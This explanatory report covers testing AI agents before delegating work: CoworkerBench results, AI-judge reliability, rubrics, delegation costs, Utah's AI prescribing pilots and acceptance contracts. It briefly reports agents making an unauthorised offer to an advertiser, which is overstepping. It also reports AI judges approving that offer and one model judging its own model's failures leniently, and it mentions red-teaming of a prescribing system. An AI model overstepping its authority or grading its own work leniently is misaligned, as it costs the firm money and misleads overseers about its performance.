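The professionals often failed too. Those who worked without an AI assistant met 39.6% of the checks, although they were new to the company and their clock ran eight times faster than normal. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of tasks on a single attempt, 84.0% at least once in three attempts, and only 50.0% on all three. On average, the models passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work and 61.3% of those on discretion and fairness. With more reasoning effort, they failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often.

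DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive open model, marked every check. Barres and colleagues compared its verdicts with those it gave on repeat markings, with those of GPT-6.2 Astra, and with those of human reviewers who had not seen DeepSeek's verdicts.

| Comparison | What they marked | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge with itself, three markings | Whole runs | 98.1% | 0.97 |
| AI judge with another AI judge | Single checks | 96.6% | 0.89 |
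| AI judge with a human reviewer | Single checks | 93.1% | 0.71 |
| Human reviewer with a second reviewer | Single checks | 90.4% | 0.61 |

The two highest figures don't show that the judge is right, because a judge could return the same wrong verdict every time, and two AI judges could make the same mistake. In the tests of τ-bench, for example, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged at least six tasks that the human researchers considered sound.

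The comparison with people is better evidence. Reviewers agreed with the judge more often than with each other, but most checks are passes, which makes agreement easy. Among 234 answers in which a reviewer failed a check, the judge had passed that check in 29.5%. The judge had failed only 3.3% of the checks that a reviewer passed.

The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and reached a shared verdict on all the checks they had reviewed in 150 runs. The judge's verdict matched theirs on 94.7% of those runs. In the other eight, the judge passed a run that the reviewers failed. It passed 73 runs in total, so about 11% of its passes were wrong by the reviewers' standard. The reviewers had seen the judge's verdicts by then, which could have made them agree more. The runs they reviewed were earlier ones by two models, mostly on earlier versions of the tasks, and nobody reviewed the final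 runs behind the published scores.

The detailed checks made a great difference. Barres and colleagues gave five models the transcripts of 446 runs, but not the checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of them identified only 22% to 38% of the runs that the main judge had failed. GPT-6.2 Astra identified 69% but also rejected 30% of the runs that had passed, and it was much worse at spotting failures by its own model than failures by other models. In the two runs where the agent made the television advertiser an unapproved offer, the five models approved its work on all 30 readings. Some described the offer and said the agent was entitled to make it.

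If the invoice firm asks a language model whether a reply "looks good", the model may likewise approve an unauthorized concession. The firm has to write down what the agent may not do, and then compare the model's verdicts with its own clerks' verdicts.

### Serious failures and a sample rubric

With a points system, good work on easy items can make up for a dangerous mistake. Some medical examinations prevent this by treating certain errors as critical. For example, a candidate who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy might fail whatever their total score. Some tests of agents have a similar rule. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, FrontierCode uses a weighted rubric, but a submission that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero.

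Suppose a supplier bills the invoice firm $4,800 for 400 filters at $12 each and asks why it hasn't been paid. The contract price is $11 each for orders of more than 300, and the delivery note shows that only 380 filters arrived. The firm owes 380 × $11, or $4,180, and disputes the other $620. Under the agent's instructions, only the contracts manager may agree to pay a disputed amount.

| What the marker looks for | Where to check | Points |
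|---|---|---|
| States that the firm owes $4,180 | Reply | 3 |
| Puts a hold on the $620 and changes nothing else | Ledger | 3 |
| Explains the price difference and the 20 missing filters | Reply, contract and delivery note | 2 |
| Asks for a corrected invoice or a credit note | Reply | 1 |
| Is clear and courteous | Reply | 1 |
| **Serious failure:** offers or agrees to pay any of the $620 without the contracts manager's written approval | Reply, ledger and log | Fails whatever the total |

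The reply needs eight of the ten points to meet the standard. A wrong amount or ledger entry is enough to fail it, but a curt tone is not. A reply that earns all ten points still fails if it offers to split the $620 as a gesture of goodwill.

The rubric should include borderline cases, as the checks in CoworkerBench do. For example, the agent may tell the supplier that the contracts manager will consider the $620, but offering to pay it is a serious failure even if the agent withdraws the offer an hour later, because the supplier may have kept the first email. The rule must also appear somewhere the agent could have found it, or the test will penalize the agent for the firm's poor instructions.

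The firm should keep the list of serious failures short. If a marker wrongly finds each serious failure in 2% of good replies, a rubric that lists ten could fail about 18% of good replies. Clerks should count serious failures separately from ordinary ones, because the pass mark may allow a few ordinary failures but no serious ones.

### How lenient marking changes the failure rate

A marker can pass bad replies or fail good ones. If f is the true failure rate, m the share of bad replies that the marker passes, and a the share of good replies that it fails, then

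measured failure rate = f(1 − m) + (1 − f)a.

The CoworkerBench judge's errors on single checks, compared with one blind reviewer, were close to 30% for m and 3% for a. A marker with those error rates on whole replies would give these results:

| True failure rate | Measured, if the marker passes 30% of bad replies | Measured, if it also fails 3% of good ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
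| 40% | 28.0% | 29.8% |

In the last column, the two errors almost cancel when the true failure rate is 10%. But the same marker more than doubles the measured failure rate of a very good agent and makes a poor agent look better than it is. The measured difference between the two agents shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 25, so lenient marking can also make it harder to choose between products.

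The invoice firm measured a failure rate of 9.7%, or 1,160 failures a year. If its marker passed 30% of the bad replies of every type but never failed a good one, the true rate would be 13.8%, or about 1,660 failures a year. With this marker, the firm would also need 85 tasks without a recorded failure, instead of 59, to rule out a true failure rate of 5%.

To correct the estimate, the firm has to re-mark some of the passes as well as the failures. Suppose an AI judge marks 600 randomly chosen replies, passing 540 and failing 60. A clerk re-marks all 60 failures and a random 100 of the passes, which takes about 27 hours instead of the 100 needed for the whole set. The clerk decides that 6 of the failures were acceptable and 4 of the 100 passes were not. That leaves 54 confirmed failures, plus an estimated 22 among the 540 passes (4%). The corrected failure rate is about 13%, compared with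 the judge's 10%. Because the clerk found only four bad replies among the passes, the rate could plausibly be from 10% to 18%.

The clerk should receive the 160 replies in random order, without the judge's verdicts. In CoworkerBench, agreement between the reviewers and the judge rose from 93.1% to 96.3% after the reviewers saw its verdicts.

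## Deciding how much to delegate: pass marks, pilots and acceptance tests

A failure rate of 9.7% would be excellent in some jobs and unacceptable in others. The invoice firm has to compare what the agent's failures would cost with what the firm would save on clerks' time. The comparison also gives it a pass mark, the result an agent must reach before the firm delegates work to it.

### When delegation pays

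A firm can have a clerk answer a query, have the agent answer it alone, or have the agent draft a reply that a clerk reviews before it goes out. A clerk's answer costs *h*, running the agent costs *a*, and a review costs *r*. The agent fails on a share *p* of queries. Review catches a share *d* of errors, and an error that nobody catches costs the firm *L* on average.

If the agent works alone, the firm pays a for every query and L for every failure, an average of a + pL. With review, it pays a + r for every query. When the reviewer catches a bad reply, a clerk answers the query again for h. When the reviewer misses one, the firm loses L. The average cost is then

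a + r + p[dh + (1 − d)L].

Suppose a clerk's answer costs $9, a run of the agent $1 and a review $3. An uncaught error costs $100, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. Setting the costs equal, two at a time, gives three break-even failure rates:

| Options compared | Formula | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone or agent with review | r / [d(L − h)] | 4.1% |
| Agent alone or clerk | (h − a) / L | 8.0% |
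| Agent with review or clerk | (h − a − r) / [dh + (1 − d)L] | 18.4% |

The firm should skip review if the agent fails on fewer than 4.1% of queries, review every reply if it fails on 4.1% to 18.4%, and leave the work with clerks if it fails more often. The 8% figure matters only if the firm has nobody to review the replies. Between 4.1% and 8%, the agent alone is cheaper than a clerk, but the agent with review is cheaper still.

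At 9.7%, each query would cost $10.70 with the agent alone and $6.60 with review. Reviewing all 12,000 replies would save the firm about $28,000 a year compared with using clerks alone. Review is also a fairly safe choice across the estimate's rough range of 3% to 17%. At 17%, a reviewed reply would cost $8.60, slightly less than a clerk's, while the agent alone would cost $18. At 3%, review would be unnecessary but would add only about 80 cents a query.

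The firm can do better by deciding separately for each type of query. The table uses the same costs throughout and rounds to the nearest ten cents.

| Type of query | Failure rate | Clerk | Agent alone | Agent with review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price or status check | 5.0% | $9.00 | $6.00 | $5.40 | Review |
| Missing purchase order | 6.7% | $9.00 | $7.70 | $5.80 | Review |
| Duplicate or credit note | 10.0% | $9.00 | $11.00 | $6.70 | Review |
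| Contract dispute | 40.0% | $9.00 | $41.00 | $14.90 | Clerk |
| Change of bank details | 40.0% | $9.00 | $41.00 | $14.90 | Clerk |

If the agent drafts replies to the first three types of query and clerks keep the other two, the saving rises to about $35,500 a year. These choices are provisional because the test included so few queries of each type. The exact confidence interval for the error rate on price checks runs from 0.1% to 24.9%, so any of the three options could be the best one. For disputes, the lower end of the interval is 12.2%, and at that rate review would be cheaper than a clerk.

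### What the costs assume

The $9 cost of a clerk's answer has to include the clerk's mistakes. Of that, $7 is for the clerk's time and $2 is for errors, assuming that clerks fail on 2% of queries and each failure costs $100. If the firm counted only the $7, it would set the upper limit for reviewed delegation at 11.7% instead of 18.4%, and might reject a useful agent for making mistakes its staff also make. It can estimate the clerks' failure rate by including their old replies in the marking.

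Using one loss for every type of query is convenient but unrealistic. A wrong payment date usually leads to a second email and some annoyance. If an uncaught error on a price check costs $30, the firm can skip review at any failure rate below 17.9%. Even at 24.9%, the top of the interval, the agent alone would cost about $8.50, so the firm would risk little by delegating price checks.

Errors with bank details cost far more. If an uncaught error costs $20,000 on average and clerks mishandle one request in 1,000, a clerk's answer costs $27, of which $20 is the expected loss from mistakes. Even with review, the agent would have to fail on fewer than 0.57% of requests to cost less than the clerks. Ruling out a higher rate would take 523 tasks without a failure, which is more than two years of requests. When losses are this large, the saving on labor hardly matters, so an unreviewed agent has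 to be about as accurate as the staff.

The share of errors that reviewers catch is the assumption most likely to be wrong. A clerk who has approved fifty good drafts in a row may stop opening the ledger. If reviewers caught only half of the errors, a reviewed reply would cost $9.30 at a failure rate of 9.7%, and the firm would lose money by delegating the whole inbox. To break even, reviewers must catch 53% of errors. The firm can measure the share by putting known bad replies into the review queue and blocking them from reaching suppliers. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the exact 95% interval is 56% to 94%, so even a test of that size only just supports the plan.

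Reviewers also reject some good replies, but if they did so 3% of the time, the extra work would add only about 24 cents a query, too little to change most of these choices. Setup costs could matter more, since the vendor's fees and the work of connecting the agent to the ledger must be subtracted from the $35,500. The firm also saves money on clerks' time only if it has other work for them or employs fewer of them.

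The formula uses an average loss, so it gives the same result whether 200 errors are spread over a year or happen in one afternoon. An agent can make that many errors in an afternoon if someone changes an invoice template and the agent misreads the new one every time. If suppliers then stop shipments, the errors may cost the firm more than 200 times as much as a single error. The firm can limit this loss by capping the number of replies the agent may send in a day.

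### From break-even rate to pass mark

The firm should calculate its pass mark before anyone has seen the results and has a favorite vendor to defend. It must also decide how strong the evidence needs to be. To rule out a failure rate of 18.4% with 95% confidence, it needs 15 tasks with no failures or 24 with only one. The agent failed on 1 of 20 price checks, so it would narrowly miss that standard, even though its observed failure rate of 5% is far below the limit.

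Insisting on 95% confidence may be too strict for a decision the firm can reverse within a week. The average cost rises linearly with the failure rate, so a firm that wants the lowest expected cost should go by its best estimate of that rate. For price checks, the best estimate clearly favors delegation with review. If the agent is worse than expected, the reviewers will see many bad drafts and the firm can stop delegating.

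Ending review calls for stronger evidence, because the firm would also stop seeing most of the errors. At a loss of $100 per error, it would want to rule out a failure rate of 4.1%, which takes 72 tasks without a failure. That would add a lot of work to an offline test, but about 115 price checks arrive each week, so reviewers would see 72 of them in the first few days of a pilot. The firm can therefore set a modest pass mark for starting a reviewed pilot and a much stricter one for letting the agent work alone.

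### Four stages of delegation

Organizations can hand over work in stages, and each stage reveals something the previous one could not.

| Stage | Who answers the supplier | What the firm learns | What it still can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sample | Nobody, since the cases are old | A first failure rate for each type of query | Current records and the live mix of work |
| Shadow running | A clerk | How the agent copes with today's queries, and how often clerks fail | How suppliers react to the agent |
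| Pilot with approval | The agent, after a clerk approves | Suppliers' reactions, review time and the share of errors caught | What happens when nobody checks first |
| Spot checks | The agent | Whether the failure rate stays low | Most individual errors |

If the invoice firm ran the agent in shadow for four weeks, with clerks still answering the suppliers, it could test the agent on about 920 live queries, including 74 contract disputes and 18 changes of bank details. The runs would cost about $920. Marking every reply would take roughly 150 hours, so the firm would mark replies to a random selection of each type of query, and perhaps to all 18 bank-detail requests.

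The firm has to keep the clerks' work and the agent's separate. If clerks can read the agent's drafts, they may copy them, and the agent will look better than it is. The agent should work on each query as soon as it arrives, because even an hour later the clerk may already have corrected the ledger. The firm can then have a third person, who doesn't know which reply is which, judge the cases where the two differ. It should also check some cases where they agree, because both may have relied on the same wrong record.

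This stage also measures the clerks' own failure rate, which is the figure missing from the cost rule. A firm that measures only its agent will probably compare it with an idealized clerk.

In a pilot with approval, suppliers receive the agent's messages for the first time. Some will reply with questions the agent must answer, so the firm can see whether the agent can handle a whole dispute or only the opening letter. The firm can also time the reviews. Its budget of $3 per review allows clerks less time than they spent marking each test reply, so they may need longer or miss more mistakes.

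Approval rates from a pilot tend to overstate how well the agent performs. A reviewer who reads a fluent draft first may not think of a question it leaves out, whereas a clerk starting from the supplier's email might. To check for such omissions, the firm can have a second clerk answer some of the same queries without seeing the agent's drafts.

Spot checks come last because they measure errors more than they prevent them. If clerks review 10% of replies and catch 80% of the errors in them, they stop only 8% of all errors. Spot checks therefore make sense only for queries where using the agent alone is already the cheapest choice. Different types of query can be at different stages. After two months, the firm might spot-check replies about prices, review each reply about duplicates before sending it, and still run disputes in shadow.

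### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing staged delegation on a more dangerous job. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments there. The system assesses facial images and clinical data, and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In a second stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterward, each day. Later, physicians review a weekly sample.

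The state sets conditions as well as patient numbers, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. After hundreds of cases, the company can apply to move to the next stage only if the AI and the physicians agreed in at least 95% of them and the system missed no "hard stops". A hard stop is a rule that blocks a patient or refers them to a physician, for example because they are pregnant, are under 18 or have severe acne.

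The two accounts also differ on the later stages. The state describes weekly reviews followed by monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions, while the press account describes daily reviews followed by weekly samples. A requirement of hundreds of cases is also hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients, unless many of them receive several prescriptions. The binding safety protocol is in a schedule to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), and the parties can amend the protocol if they all sign.

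The 95% standard is a real pass mark, but a test on 100 cases would give an imprecise result. If physicians disagreed with 5 of 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%. A disagreement may not be a failure either, since two good dermatologists may choose different creams. The rule on hard stops looks stricter, but its strength depends on how many of the tested patients have one. If only ten do and the system catches them all, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients in the long run. The invoice firm would have the same problem if it relied on the few fraudulent requests that happened to arrive during a pilot.

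The company says that before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. ASCO AI in Oncology reports this figure but not the number of cases. It also quotes the law professor Sara Gerke, who points out that a state can waive only its own rules and asks whether the system needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration. The state replies that its pilots do not affect federal authority.

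An earlier Utah pilot shows why the cases in a stage matter as much as their number. A company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) would require physicians to approve renewals for the first 250 patients, review the next 1,000 afterward, and then check 5% to 10% each month. The approved list ranged from vitamins to blood thinners, so the system could have completed the first stage mostly on low-risk renewals.

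The state later changed the rule so that each group of medications has to reach 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the state must still approve the move. This is the same idea as sampling each type of invoice query separately. If the firm ended review after 250 good replies of any kind, about 125 of them would be price checks and only 5 would involve bank details.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argues that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a physician still reviewed every refill. Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), objects to the next stage, when human review becomes "episodic rather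 than continuous."

The state's reply is reasonable for the first stage, provided the physicians review carefully, but it can't justify the later stages. Whether those are justified depends on how rare and how harmful the remaining errors are. Utah has tried to limit the harm by excluding controlled substances and unstable patients, and it says it demands more evidence as the risk rises. Pilots like Nolla's must also report any severe adverse event to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. An invoice firm could likewise return to reviewing every invoice after any serious failure, without waiting to see whether the average has changed.

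The evidence from the Doctronic pilot was still limited about three months after launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged that safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users. The state had only anecdotes about benefits because most of the planned measurements belong to later phases.

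### What companies do

Few companies publish their pass marks, so evidence about ordinary practice comes mostly from surveys and executives' accounts. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, which asked whether organizations let agents put code or system changes into live use after automated evaluation, without human approval. Among organizations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this for some changes or were building toward it within a year was 75% in July 2026 and 56% in August.

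The headline figure of 56% combines the 32% that already allowed such changes in August, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that were working toward it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organizations that deploy autonomous agents, so the margin of error on the 56% would be about 9 percentage points even if the sample were random.

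Each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The share with the final say over AI purchases rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. That doesn't explain the drop in support, because support also fell within this group, from 88% to 61%. But reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. The surveys are better evidence that companies are divided in practice than that about a fifth of them changed their minds over the summer.

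Among August respondents whose organizations test AI before deployment, 61% said that in the previous year at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal testing and then caused a failure that affected customers. This figure is a share of respondents, not a failure rate for features, so a company that released one faulty feature and 99 good ones counts the same as a company whose only feature failed. It still suggests that many internal tests miss errors that customers notice, which is a good reason to keep some review after an agent passes.

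*Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes a few companies' experiences, including that of the mining company Freeport-McMoRan, which uses agents to process sales invoices. These invoices are complicated because prices depend on the by-products in each load. The company used the agents for six months on about $500 million of invoices for a single product line, then planned to extend them to others. Its chief information officer reports significant savings and says the company has specific measures for each process, but the article gives no error rate.

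Salesforce started with hundreds of agents and later cut back to a few that it strongly believed would bring specific benefits. A Salesforce executive said the company had "chased too much all at once." At Kyndryl, a technology services company, managers spent the first year counting agents before they concluded that the count wasn't very informative.

These accounts fit the case for starting with one type of work, but they can't show how often it succeeds. *Fortune* chose the companies from those that ranked highest for agents in its survey, so firms that gave up on agents are missing. Salesforce also sells the kind of agents it described.

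### Writing the test into the contract

A buyer that finds problems after signing may have little power to get them fixed. An acceptance test, which a system must pass before the buyer accepts it, gives the vendor a reason to fix them first. US federal guidance directs agencies to test AI systems on their own data, and the General Services Administration's contract terms let the government run its own assessments. The contract also has to specify what result counts as a pass.

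The invoice firm could test the agent on 60 new queries, drawn at random from the three types it wants to delegate with review, and accept the agent if it fails on six or fewer. An agent that fails on 6.3% of queries, the current estimate for those types combined, would pass about 92% of the time, while one that fails on 18.4%, the break-even point, would pass about 6% of the time. If the firm later wanted to end review, it would need a second, stricter test.

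Before the first run, the vendor and the firm should agree a contract that identifies the exact model, scaffold and settings, and gives the firm sole control over drawing the queries. It should also include the marking rubric, name someone independent to decide disputed marks, and list the serious failures that end the test whatever the total mark. If the agent fails, the vendor might get one more attempt on new queries, but unlimited attempts would let a poor agent pass by luck. If the second attempt also fails, the firm can leave without paying.

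If every handover, meaning a query that the agent passes to a clerk, counts as a failure, the vendor has a reason to make the agent guess, but if handovers never count, an agent could pass by handing over everything. A handover costs the firm $10, which is $1 more than giving the query straight to a clerk but far less than an uncaught error. The contract could therefore leave justified handovers out of the failure count and separately require the agent to complete, say, 80% of queries. Utah treats a referral to a physician as a sign that the system is working correctly, and writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by making fewer referrals.

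Utah's agreements are permits rather than purchase contracts, but a buyer could borrow other terms from them. Doctronic's draft agreement requires monthly reports on how often physicians and the AI agree, with separate rates for approvals and denials. An overall rate could be high even if the system approved nearly everything, because most requests deserve approval. The company must also submit excerpts from a random sample of successes and failures, and either side can end the agreement at any time. Nolla's agreement bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

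Doctronic's draft names the measures for each phase, such as agreement with physicians and the share of requests that patients refer to a person, but gives no pass marks for them. Buyers should avoid this omission, because they and the vendor could accept that the agreement rate was 91% and still disagree about whether the system had passed.

### Whether to skip the sample

Some managers will object that testing delays a useful product, and that the firm would learn more from a closely supervised pilot. For the invoice firm, they are partly right. Preparing and marking 60 queries takes about 50 hours, and each month without the agent costs about $3,000 in lost savings. A pilot would test the agent on about 230 queries a week, with real records and suppliers. If the agent failed on 30% of them, reviewed delegation would cost about $3 more per query than using clerks, or perhaps $700 in the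 first week, but the reviewers would notice the problem within days.

The calculation changes for errors that are rare and expensive. About 20 requests to change bank details arrive in a month. If the agent fails on 40% of them, as it did in the test, and reviewers miss a fifth of its failures, an average of 1.6 errors will get through. At $20,000 each, the expected loss for the month is about $32,000, nearly a year of the project's savings. The firm would learn from a supervised pilot that the agent can't handle these requests, but the sample of five already gave it strong grounds for keeping them out of the pilot.

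A pilot also depends on reviewers whose accuracy nobody has measured. Adding the nine failed replies from the offline sample to the review queue would show how many of them the reviewers catch. A firm with four possible vendors can also test them all on the same past queries, whereas piloting each in turn would take months and confuse its suppliers.

The firm can start the next stage for some queries before it finishes the current one for the rest. It could test 20 price checks in a few days, then start a reviewed pilot on price checks alone while it keeps preparing the harder cases. Price checks make up half of its inbox, so this would remove most of the delay that managers worry about.

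## How far and how long a passed test holds

Suppose the invoice agent passes its acceptance test and works well for three months. A manager then suggests that it could also answer customers who query the firm's own bills, since the work looks much the same. In the same week, the vendor replaces the model. The firm has tested neither the new work nor the new model.

### From one kind of work to another

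If a clerk can settle a contract dispute, an employer can safely assume the clerk can look up a payment date. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI in the same way. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but it did no better on the problems people found easy than on the hard ones. The 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to do better on the easy problems. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

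In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. With ten problems of each kind, the best plan was to give only the hard ones to the AI, which would average 14.4 successes, compared with 13.2 for giving it everything. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything. When it was presented as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best plan rose from 55% to 73%. An accounts department might therefore do better to show its clerks the agent's success rate for each type of query than to introduce it as a new colleague.

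The same habit can make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Of the parents who saw answers that stayed near the topic, 49% then asked for a link to the chatbot. Only 39% asked for it after seeing equally unhelpful answers that strayed far from the topic.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

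People generalize from only some of the answers they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples in which someone saw a model answer one question and then predicted whether it would answer another correctly. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change the prediction. But a correct answer can mislead people when the next question looks related. For example, people became more confident in Llama-2 after it correctly tracked which soccer players had swapped positions, but it then failed an almost identical problem.

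Vafa and colleagues also calculated how well eight models would match the expectations of users with different standards. GPT-4 matched best when users needed to be only 50% confident before relying on a model, but worst when they needed to be 99% confident. The second result is weak evidence that better models are riskier, because the users were simulated and GPT-4's score (0.379) was close to the best model's (0.392). All the models in these experiments are now old, so the results are better evidence of how people reason than of what current agents can do.

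An agent's strengths cluster differently from a person's partly because its training covers some kinds of task densely and others thinly. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with planks sagging between them. If half of the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters, the average span is 5 meters. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so a person crossing it is, on average, on a span of 6.8 meters. Users who can't see the gaps will likewise meet more errors than an average over the spans would suggest. A random sample of the firm's own queries avoids this distortion because it contains each kind of query as often as staff meet it, but it can't reveal gaps in work missing from the task pool.

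As with benchmarks, rankings may carry over better than success rates, so the better of two agents on suppliers' queries could still fail too often on customers' queries. Before giving the agent customers' queries, the firm should test it on a new sample drawn from its customers' emails. It can use the same pass mark if the costs of errors and review haven't changed.

### From short tasks to long ones

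New work may also take more steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It will complete 0.99^10, or 90%, of ten-step tasks, but only 0.99^100, or 37%, of hundred-step tasks.

The invoice agent succeeded on 95% of price checks. If a price check takes three steps and a contract dispute takes thirty, this model predicts success on 0.95^10, or about 60%, of disputes, which is also the rate in the firm's test. The match is weak evidence for the model, because each step of a dispute is probably harder than a step of a price check and the firm tested only ten disputes.

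In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of a half-life to METR's data on agents, which measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, an agent has a half-life h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success rate on tasks of length t is 0.5^(t/h). An agent with a half-life of four hours would complete 80% of 77-minute tasks and 99% of three-and-a-half-minute tasks.

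In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. A later analysis by Hamilton raised t/h to a power and found that the power was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. With a power of 0.7, the same agent would complete 32% of eight-hour tasks instead of 25%. But it would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to 48 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of up to about half a minute. The lower success rate on short tasks matters more for a firm with thousands of short queries, because an agent that can do hours of work may still fail too many simple lookups.

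*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against task length can't establish that an agent becomes safer as it gets further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a 0.1% risk of failure at every step, and the other half have a 5% risk. The agent would complete 79% of ten-step tasks. A model that assumes the same risk at every step of every task would then predict 10% success on hundred-step tasks, but the true rate would be 46%, with almost all the successes coming from the easier half. The risk of failure per step therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it never changes within any one task.

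Repeated runs suggest that tasks differ in this way. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. The open model Qwen3-8B worked through 100 chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. It attempted each chain eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the same chain continued to step 48. Squaring the short-task rate predicts that 76% of the long runs would be correct throughout, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% were.

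The same thing happened in three more experiments, one of them with a model from another developer. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. Both models were fairly small and did arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office agents. Restarting from a correct result may be more useful to a firm. In a long dispute, a clerk could confirm the amount owed before the agent starts a fresh session to draft the settlement.

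Studies of more realistic tasks find that success usually falls with length, but they can't isolate the cause. For example, an agent may take many steps because it has already gone wrong. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks and found lower success on those that needed more actions, but it didn't claim that length caused the failures. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a common scaffold solved 39 of 46 software tasks (85%) when its runs were short and 34 of 98 (35%) when they were long. A different scaffold succeeded in 50% of its longer runs.

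A longer task can even help. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that an early departure from the usual sequence of tools did less damage in longer tasks, and suggests that the agent had more chances to recover. So no single formula will convert the invoice agent's results on price checks into a failure rate for disputes. The firm has to include long cases in its sample, preferably as a separate stratum, and record the step where each failed run first went wrong.

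### Inferring abilities instead of sampling tasks

No organization can sample every task it might delegate. The main alternative is to measure an AI system's underlying abilities and compare them with what each task requires. Knowing that a high jumper can clear two meters is more useful than knowing that the jumper cleared 85% of past attempts at unknown heights, because someone who can clear two meters will probably clear any lower bar.

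Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried this approach in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, a study led from the University of Cambridge. They began with 18 capabilities, such as working memory, planning and understanding other people's beliefs. Two language models rated about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks on how much of each capability they require, from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). The models' ratings didn't agree for attention or prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both. They merged the other 16 into eight broader capabilities, because questions that required one often required others too.

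Next, they ran six AI systems from Google and OpenAI on the questions. A statistical model estimated each system's level on each capability from which questions it got right and wrong. In this model, the chance of success depends on the gap between the system's level and the level the question requires, and the weakest relevant capability counts most. All six systems were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of the others in planning.

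To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six occupational domains, from warehouse work to customer service, and kept 410 responses. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. The suitability score combines the two sets of results:

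log S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Here c is the system's level on a capability, on a logarithmic scale, and w is that capability's share of the points.

If the invoice clerks gave 40 points to language, 30 to factual knowledge and 30 to planning, the six systems' average levels of 4.0, 5.6 and 2.0 would give a score of 3.9. This is almost as high as the language level because strong knowledge makes up for weak planning. Strong knowledge might not make up for weak planning in a contract dispute, where an agent that knows the rules but acts in the wrong order could still concede money.

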